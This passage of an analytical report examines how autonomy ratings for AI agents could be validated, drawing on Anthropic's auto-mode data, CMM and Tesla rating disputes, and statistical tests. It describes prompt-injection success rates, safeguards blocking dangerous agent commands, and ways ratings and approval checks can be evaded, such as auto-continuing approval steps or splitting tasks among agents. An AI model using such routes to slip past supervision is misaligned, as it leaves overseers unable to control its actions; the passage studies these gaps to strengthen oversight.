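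### The session comparison

Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. "Serious" here meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

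These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts whose users had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then graded the harm and how clearly the user had requested it. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it graded. It also doesn't say what share of each group its systems had flagged, and knowing those shares could change the conclusion.

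Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind. If the systems flagged 1% of the manual sessions, the 6.3% of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would number 63. If they flagged 3% of the auto mode sessions, the 2.4% that were seriously harmful would number 72. Auto mode would then have more seriously harmful sessions among those flagged, despite its lower percentage. If the systems instead flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than it appears from the published figures.

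The users also chose their mode, and at least some chose manual approval because the work was risky. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who normally uses auto mode but leaves it when he works on live infrastructure, to check each tool call himself. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro also leaves auto mode when Claude Code reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. Two examples don't show how common this is, but Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. If many users follow that advice, sessions with manual approval will have more opportunities for serious harm, and more serious harm could occur in them even if approval works well.

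"Manual approval" may not mean that someone reviewed everything. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off nearly all checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command. An agent in manual mode could therefore be running commands that the user approved weeks earlier.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because auto mode lets its agent work longer and the company reports that business customers who adopt it propose about 25% more code changes. That interest is a reason to want the missing counts and an independent repeat of the experiment, but it doesn't explain a difference as large as 143 against 937.

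### Scales that treat approval as safer

On the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, Claude Code with a prompt before every action would be at level 1. In auto mode it would probably be at level 3, because it acts alone within limits and stops or asks when the safeguard blocks it. The alliance would demand stricter controls for auto mode, even though its safeguard caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the prompts did. The scale correctly describes how much a person is involved, but a regulator would be wrong to assume that the version with more human involvement is safer.

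The experiment compared human approval with an automated check, not with the absence of any safeguard, so it doesn't show that agents become safer when people simply stop supervising them. A company that removed its approval prompts without replacing them would lose the 143 refusals and gain no automated blocks. An agent with no check and an agent in auto mode might both count as highly autonomous, so a study that put them in one category would average two very different risks.

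The regression can separate them if the validator adds a term for automated checks, and recording which model the agent uses would also help. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, on several agents in July 2026. When the agents had neither approval prompts nor an automated check, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A scale based on approval settings would put all these agents at the same level.

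With automated checks on, the rates fell to zero for the Anthropic models and 5.83% for OpenAI's. In this test, the choice of model affected the rates more than the choice of mode. The figures show how much risk can vary within a level, but they don't fairly rank the finished products, because the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser tools and OpenAI updated its automated check shortly before Anthropic published the results.

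A safeguard can also improve while the level stays the same. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode's check against synthetic attacks. Anthropic used the results to strengthen the check, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. An incident rate for "level 3 with an automated check" would therefore need to specify a date and a software version, and might be obsolete within months.

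Anthropic's rollout of auto mode could provide better evidence than its session comparison. From 14 August, auto mode was the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, while large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to choose it. Anthropic planned to change their default about a month later. During that month, many users would have been in auto mode because of their plan rather than their task. Researchers could compare how the rate of serious incidents per tool call changed in the two groups, counting everyone who got the new default, even those who switched back to manual approval for dangerous work. The groups differ in other ways, so this would be weaker evidence than assigning the default at random. But it would avoid the main flaw in the published comparison, and Anthropic would already have most of the data.

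## Checking whether ratings can be gamed

A level that predicts incidents today may stop predicting them once money depends on it. Gaming means changing a rating without changing the property it is meant to measure, and vendors of AI agents have reasons both to raise and to lower their ratings. A high level helps to sell the product. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that companies and the press often promote autonomy as a breakthrough. A buyer who wants work done overnight will also prefer an agent that can do it alone. But if legal duties begin at level 4, a lower level saves the vendor the cost of audits and monitoring, so the same company could advertise its coding agent as fully autonomous and declare it to a regulator as level 3.

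The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." When no rule rewards approval prompts, a company turns them on because the work is risky or it distrusts the agent, so the setting gives some evidence of how people supervise the agent. Once a rule exempts agents with approval prompts from an audit, some companies will turn the prompts on for that reason alone.

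Suppose 100 agents at level 3 cause 2 incidents per million tool calls, 100 agents at level 4 cause 6, and every agent makes the same number of calls. If vendors relabel 40 typical level 4 agents as level 3, the rate at level 3 rises to about 3.1. The rate at level 4 is then about twice the rate at level 3, down from three times, although no agent behaves differently. A validation study that finished before the rule took effect would still show the threefold difference.

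### Maturity levels as a condition for contracts

Software companies' incentive was mainly to claim high levels on the CMM. Bidders for major US defence systems who lacked level 3 or its equivalent had to submit a plan for managing the risk, according to Route Fifty's *Feds must weigh worth of vendors' CMM claims* (2002). Flowe and Thordahl (1994), two Air Force captains, noted that a proposed policy would require level 3 of every bidder for Air Force software, although no substantial data yet showed that higher-rated contractors did better on cost and schedule.

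One organisation had reached level 5 in 1993, and by 2002, 86 said they had. The number of organisations in the Software Engineering Institute's (SEI) survey had grown about tenfold, which would explain about ten of the 86. Many of the others may have improved, but buyers couldn't easily check because the SEI did not vouch for the claims.

In *Bursting the CMM Hype*, Koch (2004) reported an appraiser's story about an executive at a level 1 company who asked, "How much for a Level 2?" The appraiser walked out, but her colleague stayed and the company got its rating. This is one anonymous story about events ten years earlier. Koch had better evidence of a subtler practice. All the service companies he interviewed applied their level to the whole company, although appraisers had examined only 10% to 30% of their projects. Another appraiser found that managers had coached every developer before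 the interviews, at a company good enough to get its level without coaching. O'Connell (2000), in *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*, had already listed coaching and unsuitable sample projects among the practices that distorted ratings.

A recheck of one large defence programme shows that a level could reveal little about a particular project. *Use of CMMI in Acquisition Environments* (Gallagher and Adams, 2006) describes a programme with more than ten contractors, whose sites were all at level 3 or higher on CMMI, the CMM's successor. Eighteen months after awarding the contract, the programme office appraised the joint team and found missing or outdated project plans, a poor understanding of the requirements and undefined engineering processes, problems that level 3 is supposed to rule out.

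This could happen without anyone lying, because appraisers sample projects in one part of a company and the buyer's project may be in another. In this case the contractors also brought different processes to a shared job. The problem went beyond one programme. Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues (2007) report in *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* that the agency overseeing defence contracts collected data confirming that suppliers' performance was inconsistent with their claimed ratings, but they don't say how often this happened. They also complain that companies kept a level for life and did not always use the appraised processes on new projects.

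The model's sponsors responded with rules that would suit agent ratings too:

- A rating expired after three years.
- A company's own employee could no longer lead the appraisal that set its level.
- The company had to disclose which projects the appraisers had sampled, and the SEI reviewed the result before the company could announce it.
- Documents used as evidence had to exist before the appraisal began, as Hayes (2006), in *Strengthening the Credibility of Maturity Level 4&5 Appraisals*, explains. A company could no longer write its missing plans while the appraisers were in the building.

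A year later, the SEI was planning random audits during appraisals and still deciding how much an appraiser could coach a client before losing objectivity (Hayes, 2007, *Appraisal Program Quality Report*). In *CMMI—Update and Next Steps*, Baldwin (2007) told defence buyers to ask about the processes that mattered to their own programme instead of asking for maturity levels.

However, some certified firms did improve. Gao and Gopal (2007), in *To CMM or Not to CMM?*, followed 66 Indian software vendors from 1997 to 2002. Vendors with lower costs and more exports were more likely to obtain level 3, and after they did, both their exports and their cost efficiency improved. Exports could have risen just because foreign customers trusted the label. The improvement in costs is harder to explain that way, although growth alone can lower average costs. Arora and Asundi (1999), in *Quality Certification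 and the Economics of Contract Software Development*, found that most Indian software firms saw another quality certificate, ISO 9001, as a marketing ploy, but some went on to adopt more systematic processes.

### Full Self-Driving as Level 2

Carmakers have had both incentives at once. California requires a permit to test or deploy autonomous cars, and its definition of autonomous excludes SAE Level 2, where the driver must supervise constantly. In late 2020, Tesla let selected customers try a beta version of its Full Self-Driving software on public roads, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wanted to make sure the company wasn't testing without the proper permit. Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2* reports that a Tesla lawyer replied that the feature was firmly at Level 2 and did not make the car autonomous under the DMV's definition.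 Tesla added that the software would still be Level 2 once every customer had it, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021).

That last statement mattered because SAE levels follow the manufacturer's design intent, so a feature designed for Level 4 stays Level 4 even when a test driver is watching it. A legal analysis published by Stanford CIS (2021), a centre for internet law, argued that California's testing rules applied to Full Self-Driving despite its Level 2 label. It also called the feature's name very misleading, since the cars still needed human drivers.

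There was good evidence for Tesla's classification. In its letters, Tesla listed things the software couldn't recognize or respond to, including road debris, construction zones and emergency vehicles. State senator Lena Gonzalez asked the department whether the trials endangered the public. The department replied that it had watched several demonstrations, consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, and concluded that the system was Level 2, according to techyes' *Tesla fsd beta california dmv autonomous vehicle letter*. In one demonstration, the car couldn't safely complete the whole driving task by itself. The department also said it would make sure Tesla had the right permits if the feature ever met the legal definition of an autonomous vehicle.

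The California DMV did object to what Tesla told its customers. Its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, reports a decision that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law. Tesla had claimed much less to the regulator than to buyers. The claim to the regulator kept the software outside the permit rules and was probably accurate, so this isn't a clear case of a false rating, but it shows how much can depend on a company's account of its own intentions.

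Other companies put the bolder claim into the name of the level. Nvidia and Mobileye, which supply driving systems to carmakers, have marketed products as "Level 2+", a level that SAE doesn't define. The plus sign suggests that the car does more than an ordinary Level 2 car. That may be true, but the driver has to supervise it just as closely. A vendor could similarly sell a "level 3+" agent if duties began at level 4. Regulators can easily check for this by comparing a vendor's declared level with its advertisements. They should examine the rating if, for example, the vendor of a level 3 coding agent tells customers that they can go home while it works.

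### Lowering the rating of an unchanged agent

A vendor who wants a lower autonomy level could add approval steps that the agent can pass without approval. In AutoGen, the framework that Cihon and colleagues studied, an agent set to "always" seek human input after each step gets the lowest autonomy rating. But they note that the agent may continue after a delay if the developer has also set an automatic reply. If the agent waits 30 seconds at each step of a 40-step task and nobody responds, it will still finish, with only 20 minutes of extra waiting. A rater who looked up the setting would say that the agent always consults a human.

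An assessor can check whether an approval step is real by running the agent in a test environment with nobody there to approve its actions. If the agent still performs an action that supposedly needs approval, the step isn't real. This test won't detect a person who approves everything without reading. That is a serious problem, because testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only about one dangerous command in seven. To detect it, the assessor needs to examine records from real use, such as how long people take to answer, or insert a few harmless fake requests that a careful reader would reject.

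A vendor could also split one task among several agents. Suppose the online shop's first agent suggests refunds, a second approves or rejects them, and a third pays the approved ones. The first agent only gives advice, and the third never acts without approval, so both could receive low ratings. Yet together the three pay refunds without involving anyone at the shop. A milder version occurs in AutoGen, where one agent can talk to a person while it runs many others that never do. An assessor should therefore trace each consequential action back to the last person who could have stopped it.

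A third way for a vendor to game a rating is to ship its agent with approval prompts on by default, declare the level for that setting, and leave customers to turn the prompts off. Defaults do have some influence. Cihon and colleagues found that developers who built on AutoGen mostly kept its defaults, although one project, Composio, consistently overrode the one that confines code to a protected container. But if 70% of an agent's tool calls come from deployments with the prompts off, the declared level describes only the other 30%. The rating is equally misleading whether or not the vendor intended this.

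Finally, a company can keep an old rating after the agent has changed. A coding agent rated when it could only edit files may later get a connector that lets it publish its changes without asking. The old rating is then wrong, even if the vendor has done nothing dishonest. The CMM had the same problem because companies could keep their level for life, but an agent's tools can change in an afternoon.

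### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates that set a maximum autonomy level for an agent, which would make some gaming harder. To get one, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body then runs private tests and issues the certificate if the results support the case. The idea of an autonomy case comes from safety cases, in which a developer argues that a system is safe for a given use.

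When the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment change, the developer has to renew the certificate with an updated agent and case, though the review may be quicker for a minor update. This rule suits agents better than the CMMI's three-year limit because it ties renewal to the changes that make a rating wrong.

| Route to a misleading rating | Would the certificate prevent it? | What else it would need |
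|---|---|---|
| Approvals that nobody reads | No | Records of how people respond to requests in real use |
| A task split among agents | Only if the issuer rates them as one system | A rule that traces approvals back to a person |
| A cautious default that customers switch off | Only if the issuer tests every setting that customers can reach | A lock on the setting, or a rating for the least cautious one |
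| New tools after the rating | Yes, if someone reports the change | An automatic comparison of the current tools with the certified ones |

The first gap is the hardest to close. An evaluator will probably read an agent's requests, so the private tests would show that the agent asks but not whether a busy customer pays attention. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4. They add that a level 4 agent that can earn money after one simple approval may be about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns it alone. If extra duties began at level 5, a vendor could avoid them by adding that one approval.

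Their definitions make splitting possible because they count other AI systems as users, so the agent that pays the shop's refunds could pass as closely supervised. But they also define an agent as a software system that may contain several models, which would allow an issuer to prevent this by treating all three refund agents as one.

Much would also depend on who issues the certificates. The proposal allows government agencies, nonprofits and for-profit companies to do it. If vendors choose and pay the issuer, strict issuers could lose business to lenient ones. Random rechecks by someone the vendor doesn't pay would reduce this risk.

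### Looking for bunching

The easiest statistical check uses only the declared ratings. If duties begin at a boundary and vendors avoid them, an unusually large number of products will be rated just below it, a pattern analysts call bunching.

It is easiest to see when a level depends on a finer measure. Suppose duties begin when an agent can work for more than 60 minutes without approval, and vendors declare these limits:

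| Declared limit | Products |
|---|---|
| 41–50 minutes | 40 |
| 51–60 minutes | 65 |
| 61–70 minutes | 10 |
| 71–80 minutes | 35 |

A straight line between the first and last groups would put about 38 products in the second and 37 in the third. There are therefore about 27 too many just below the boundary and 27 too few just above it. But people also choose an hour simply because it is a round number, so the analyst should compare the pattern with declarations from before anyone proposed the rule.

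Bunching can also mean that the rule worked. If a vendor really cut its agent's limit from 70 minutes to 60, the agent now stops sooner, so its behavior has changed as well as its rating. Activity logs can show whether the cut was real. If an agent with a declared limit of 60 minutes often runs for 90, its rating is false.

Ratings with only a few levels give weaker evidence. In the Software Engineering Institute's *Process Maturity Profile* (2005), 232 of 782 organisations were at CMMI level 3, only 31 at level 4, and 150 at level 5. Buyers often asked for level 3 or level 5, so the low count at level 4 looks suspicious. Military and government contractors, whose customers often wanted level 3, were at that level more often than commercial organisations (36.3% against 28.4%). Commercial organisations, many of which sold to clients who wanted level 5, were at level 5 more often (21.4% against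 16.9%).

There are innocent explanations. Baldwin reports a suggestion to merge levels 4 and 5 because they are closely related, and a company that has done the work for level 4 may go straight on to level 5. Companies also choose a target and improve until they reach it, as the model's designers intended. The profile covers only appraisals reported to the SEI, so it can't show whether companies gamed their ratings.

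### Rechecking ratings blind

A stronger test has independent raters look at the products again. Suppose duties begin at level 4. A validator draws 240 products at random from those that vendors have declared at level 3 or 4, and gives the raters evidence from real deployments. The raters don't know the vendors' names or the declared levels. They produce these results:

| | Raters say level 3 | Raters say level 4 | Total |
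|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor declared level 3 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Vendor declared level 4 | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Total | 123 | 117 | 240 |

Vendors and raters agree on 207 products, or 86%, and kappa is about 0.72. An agreement study that stopped there would call the ratings fairly reliable. But the disagreements nearly all go the same way: the raters moved 30 products up into the group with duties and only 3 down out of it. McNemar's test ignores the products on which both sides agree and compares the two kinds of disagreement:

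(30 − 3)² / (30 + 3) ≈ 22.

If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 3 about once in 700,000 tries. The vendors' ratings are therefore systematically lower than the raters'.

That alone doesn't show that the duties caused the difference. The raters may be stricter than vendors about every level, or the scale may describe level 4 badly. Ordinary mistakes can also produce an uneven split. If every declaration were correct and the raters wrongly moved 10% of products, they would move 15 up and 9 down because more products started at level 3.

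The validator therefore needs to compare this result with one from a boundary where no duties begin. Suppose level 3 adds no duties, and the same raters recheck products at levels 2 and 3. If they move 14 up and 12 down, the McNemar statistic is only about 0.15. Upward moves then make up 91% of changes at the boundary with duties and 54% at the one without, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.002 in Fisher's exact test). If they instead move 28 up and 4 down at the boundary without duties, the raters probably apply the whole scale more strictly than vendors do, and the regulator should clarify the rules before accusing vendors of gaming.

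Two boundaries on one scale may differ in other ways. For example, level 4 could be harder to recognize than level 3. A better comparison would use ratings around the boundary between levels 3 and 4 from a country where that boundary has no legal effect, or from before anyone proposed the duties.

Even a shift that appears only where duties begin doesn't prove that vendors meant to deceive. A vendor may have rated the default settings while the raters looked at the settings customers use. It may have added a tool later and forgotten to update its rating. Or its lawyers may have read an ambiguous rule carefully, because a lot depended on it, and chosen the more favourable reading in good faith. Proving intent would take evidence about that vendor, such as a settings log showing that it turned on approval prompts the day before the assessment and turned them off the day after.

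## Running a full validation study

A validator can run all of these tests on the same deployments, but the order matters. If raters hear about an agent's incidents before they rate it, or a regulator picks the pass mark after seeing the results, later steps can't correct the problem. This section uses the example of a regulator who wants a trained supervisor for every coding agent at level 4 or above on the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

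Other groups may need only part of the plan. A laboratory that wants a shared vocabulary for its designers can stop after the test of order. An insurer that only sets prices needs the tests of agreement and prediction. A university group can do most of the rating without a vendor's help, but will probably need a partner to count incidents.

### Registering the use and the pass marks

The first step is to publish a dated plan that states the claim and what would count against it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends more evidence the further a claim goes beyond what was measured. An AI system that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems can probably answer textbook linear algebra questions. The claim that it reasons like a human expert needs much more evidence, since human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability.

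A regulator can conclude "this agent asked before 60% of its actions" almost directly from the data, but "agents like this need a trained supervisor" goes far beyond the data, because it is also a claim about harm and about what supervisors can prevent.

Salaudeen and colleagues' framework includes criterion validity (how well a measure predicts real outcomes) and consequential validity (the effects of using the result). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adopts other parts of the framework but omits these two. Omitting them may suit a review of existing experiments, but the regulator's case depends on both.

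The plan should also specify what kind of harm the level is supposed to predict. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies the same five levels to agents that companies build for themselves, and says that higher levels require stricter controls. The reason could be that higher-level agents have more incidents, worse incidents or incidents that take longer to notice, and testing each possibility requires different data.

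| Claim | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Raters agree on which agents are at level 4 or above | The whole 95% interval for kappa is above 0.50 |
| The levels form an order | No step up in level brings a clear fall in the registered measure |
| The level helps to predict incidents | On later data, the forecast with the level beats the best forecast without it |
| The ratings survive the rule | Blind rechecks don't raise ratings more often where duties begin than at other boundaries |

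Strict pass marks protect companies from arbitrary ratings, but they may reject a scale that is better than having no scale. Lenient pass marks may let through a scale that rates companies arbitrarily. The marks are too lenient to test the scale if nobody can describe a result that would make the regulator drop it.

### Drawing the sample

The validator has to choose between a sample that mirrors the market and one with plenty of deployments at every level. If only 10% of deployments are at level 4 or above, a random sample of 300 would include about 30 of them. A better sample might take 50 deployments from each of levels 1 to 3 and 75 from each of levels 4 and 5. To select them, the validator could guess each deployment's level from a quick look at its settings.

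The disadvantage, as with kappa, is that agreement will look better in the balanced sample than it would in the market. If each rater puts 11% of deployments on the wrong side of the level 4 boundary, a second rater would confirm about 80% of the first rater's ratings of level 4 or above in the balanced sample, but only about 48% in a market where 10% of deployments are truly at those levels.

Companies that volunteer are easy to recruit, but they may supervise their agents unusually well. A random draw from a vendor's customer list is better if the vendor will cooperate. If companies with high-level agents refuse more often than others, the sample is probably biased, and the validator should compare the settings of companies that refused with those of companies that joined.

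### Rating the deployments

Twelve raters could rate the 300 deployments, with two raters per deployment and 50 files per rater. At 40 minutes a file, the work would take 400 hours in total. The validator should rotate the pairs so that each rater shares four or five files with every other rater. This is harder to organize than fixed pairs, but it shows which raters are strict and which are lenient.

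Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, show why reviewers' batches should overlap. They studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Reviewers had scored 2,611 recordings of its interviews for faults. One reviewer, who joined partway through, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague. The agent's raw average therefore showed almost no trend, although its score, adjusted for the change in reviewers, rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. Zhang and Esposito could separate the agent's progress from the change in reviewers only because the two reviewers had scored the same batches.

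The number of deployments determines how precise the estimate of kappa will be. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a validation study of dental software, gives an approximate margin on either side of kappa:

w = 1.96 √[Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)]

Here n is the number of deployments, and Po and Pe are the observed and chance agreement, as before. If half the sample is at level 4 or above, Pe is 0.5. A kappa of 0.60 then means Po is 0.80, and 300 deployments give a margin of 0.09.

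| Deployments | Raters for each | Total ratings | 95% interval if kappa is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 150 | 2 | 300 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| 300 | 2 | 600 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| 450 | 2 | 900 | 0.53 to 0.67 |
| 300 | 3 | 900 | 0.53 to 0.67 |

The last row uses a version of the formula for three raters. With 900 ratings in total, adding deployments gives the same precision as adding raters. More deployments cover more kinds of agent, while a third rater can break ties.

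With 300 deployments and two raters, a scale whose true kappa is 0.60 would pass the example mark a little more than half the time, while one whose true kappa is 0.70 would almost always pass. The regulator should know this before choosing the mark.

Rare categories require a larger sample. In *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score*, a study of wound infections after caesarean sections, researchers expected about 10% of patients to have an infection and calculated that three raters would need 102 patients to estimate a kappa of 0.5 to within 0.2. There is rarely a simple sample-size formula for weighted kappa across all five levels, so *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* uses simulated ratings to plan the sample.

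A planning value of 0.60 is reasonable but uncertain. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), coders rated how much people delegated to AI on a five-level scale. They chose the same level half the time and never differed by more than one level, which gave a weighted kappa of 0.65.

Raters will want to record some agents as "level 3 to 4". Allowing ranges shows where the rules are unclear, although forcing a choice gives tidier data. Choudhuri and colleagues kept such labels and used a regression that treats them as ranges. Because the regulator's rule is yes-or-no, each rater should also have to say which side of the boundary the agent falls on.

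The files should omit the vendor's name, the declared level and any incidents. After each rating, the validator can ask the rater to guess the vendor. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the raters weren't really blind.

### Checking the order

The validator can check the order of the levels using logs of real work or by giving every agent the same tasks, though those tasks may not resemble the jobs that matter. The validator should start with the logs and use common tasks wherever a step between levels looks wrong.

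With this sample, the validator can estimate each step to within about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. If the time that agents work alone has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the margin is about 10 to 12 minutes. A real increase of 5 minutes could look like a drop, so the validator shouldn't merge two levels because of a small drop.

### Following the incidents

Suppose agents below level 4 cause 1 incident per 10,000 sessions, and the regulator wants to know whether agents at level 4 or above cause at least twice as many. The validator first chooses the study's power, its chance of detecting a difference that exists. With 80% power, a 5% significance level and equal use of both groups, the number of incidents needed is

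4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 65.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the power and the ln 2 from the doubled rate. The average rate would be 1.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions, so observing 65 incidents would take about 436,000 sessions. Raising the power to 90% would increase that to about 583,000.

| Rate at level 4 or above, compared with lower levels | Incidents needed | Sessions needed |
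|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 191 | 1.53 million |
| 2 times | 65 | 436,000 |
| 3 times | 26 | 130,000 |

Small differences take many events to detect. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* uses the same formula to plan a heart failure trial, which needs 1,156 events to detect a reduction of about 15%. A study also needs more sessions when they are spread unevenly across levels. If only a tenth of sessions are at level 4 or above, detecting a doubled rate takes roughly 1.1 million sessions.

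These figures assume that sessions are independent, but sessions from one deployment share the same settings, users and passwords. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. If it is 0.01 and each deployment supplies 100 sessions, the study needs

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.99

times as many sessions, or about 867,000 from 8,670 deployments.

A correlation of 0.01 is large for events this rare. It would arise if one deployment in 67 caused all the incidents, at a rate of about one per 100 sessions. The validator should therefore estimate the correlation from a pilot study. At a correlation of 0.01, a deployment never provides more information than 100 independent sessions would, so the study would need at least 4,360 deployments however long it followed each one.

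Rating each of 8,670 deployments twice would take people more than 11,000 hours, so a program or a language model would have to assign most levels from settings and logs. The validator can check the accuracy of the program or model against the 300 deployments that people rated. If the program or model puts a random 10% of deployments on the wrong side of the boundary, a twofold difference in incident rates will look like a 1.7-fold difference, and the study will need about 105 incidents instead of 65.

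Agreement between models isn't a sufficient check. *Grading the Graders* (2026) had language models use a six-level scale to classify methods for verifying AI reasoning. Clearer rules raised the models' agreement with one another from a kappa of 0.445 to about 0.77–0.84, but their agreement with the scale's author stayed between about 0.43 and 0.55.

The validator must also decide whether to observe the levels users choose or assign them at random. Observation is easier, but users may choose approval prompts because their work is dangerous. A vendor could instead randomize the default setting for new users. If 80% of users kept their default and 20% switched to the other, the ratio between the two groups would shrink from 2 to 1.5, and the trial would need about 1.3 million sessions even before allowing for clustering.

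A randomized trial can still measure harm poorly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes that are easy to score but too narrow. A trial that counted deleted files but ignored leaked passwords would be too narrow.

A finding of no difference also needs a margin of error. If a study finds 65 incidents split almost equally between the two groups, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their incident rates runs from about 0.6 to 1.6. That rules out a doubled rate but not a 50% increase. If dropping one company reverses the result, the study has too few independent incidents to support a conclusion, even if the total is large.

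### Comparing levels with simpler measures

Assigning a level is worth the effort only if no easier measure works as well, so the validator should calculate several rival measures for the same deployments.

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Number of separate systems the agent can change | Counts a draft folder and a customer database equally |
| Session length | Time the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted | Depends on the speed of the model |
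| Share of actions approved | Actions that a person approved just before they ran, divided by all actions | Includes approvals that nobody thought about |

The count of write permissions would pass the agreement test only if two assessors found the same systems, including those that a forgotten password opens. The count would also have to rise with potential damage, which probably means giving important systems more weight. Counting systems instead of passwords would stop a company from lowering its score by replacing ten narrow passwords with one that opens everything.

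Computers can record session length almost perfectly, so people can easily agree on the measurements once they use the same definition. It is harder to show that session length ranks agents correctly by autonomy. Anthropic calls the length of a turn an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because faster models and helper agents shorten turns while more ambitious tasks lengthen them. One of its fast modes generates output 2.5 times as quickly. To pass, session length would have to rise when someone removes an agent's approval prompts and stay the same when only the agent's speed changes. Vendors could also manipulate the measure by splitting one long job into several short sessions.

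The share of actions approved is easy to confuse with the approval rate. If an agent takes 100 actions, asks about 20 and gets approval for 19, the share is 19% and the approval rate is 95%. Standing permissions complicate the count. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow some commands in advance, and that most of these users had one broad enough to allow practically anything. Two analysts would have to treat such rules the same way for their counts to be comparable. A vendor could also raise the share by having the agent ask about harmless actions, so the measure should cover only consequential ones.

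Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures based on approvals. Their security system tracks which data an attacker could have influenced, and asks a person only about actions that break its rules. Human-in-the-loop load is the total number of those requests across the tasks an agent completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks the agent completes with at most k requests per task:

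TCR@k = (tasks completed with k or fewer requests) / (all tasks).

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes six without asking, two with one request each and one with four requests, and it fails the last. Its load is 6, its TCR@0 is 60% and its TCR@1 is 80%. A weaker agent that completes five tasks without asking and fails the rest has a load of 0 and a TCR@0 of 50%. Judged by load alone, the weaker agent would look more independent, because load leaves out failed tasks.

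In one comparison by Kolluri and colleagues, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without help, while an agent that took the security rules into account when planning completed 59.1%. Both measures are based on the assumption that a person would approve the requests, so they show how much approval an agent needs, not how well anyone supervises it.

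Two teams would have to label the same data and tools alike to pass the agreement test, since the labels determine when the agent must ask. The validator would have to choose k in advance to rank agents clearly, because one agent may do better at k = 0 and another at k = 3. Someone would also have to show that the scores, which come from benchmark tasks, predict incidents in real use.

The most likely way to game the measures is to bundle several requests into one. If an email contains ten tasks, Kolluri and colleagues' agent can ask the user to trust the whole email instead of approving ten actions. This cuts the number of requests from ten to one, but the user may examine that one request either more or less carefully than they would have examined each action.

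Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, combine initiative with control. Their initiative rate, IR, is the share of tasks that the agent created itself, and their consultation rate, CR, is the share for which it consulted someone. The score is

AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR),

where the two weights add up to 1. They tested it in 240 runs of a simulated supply chain, with instructions modelled on the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe. Scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97 but clustered near the top. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no clear effect for the factory or the wholesaler. A simple program played the user and approved every request, so the experiment couldn't show whether consultation prevented mistakes.

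The score depends heavily on how the agent divides its work. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, four of which it created itself, and it asks questions about five of the ten. With equal weights, it scores 0.45. If it splits its own four tasks into 34 smaller ones without asking any more questions, it scores 0.86 for the same work. To pass the agreement test, the score needs a firm rule for what counts as one task. Without one, a vendor could change the score by changing how the agent logs its work.

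The weights can also change how agents rank. With equal weights, an agent with an IR of 0.8 and a CR of 0.6 ties with one that has an IR of 0.3 and a CR of 0.1. With unequal weights, either can rank higher. The validator would have to fix the weights before testing the score against real incidents instead of simulated costs.

An attribute profile is another alternative. It keeps each property separate, so it needs no weights, but it does need a lot of data. The five attributes that Cihon and colleagues rated, with three levels each, allow 243 combinations. Even a simple model with two terms per attribute has ten terms, and would need about 100 incidents under the common rule of thumb of about ten per term. A yes-or-no split at level 4 needs only one term, which helps when incidents are rare. As a compromise, the validator could choose two or three attributes in advance, such as approval for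 consequential actions and access to live systems.

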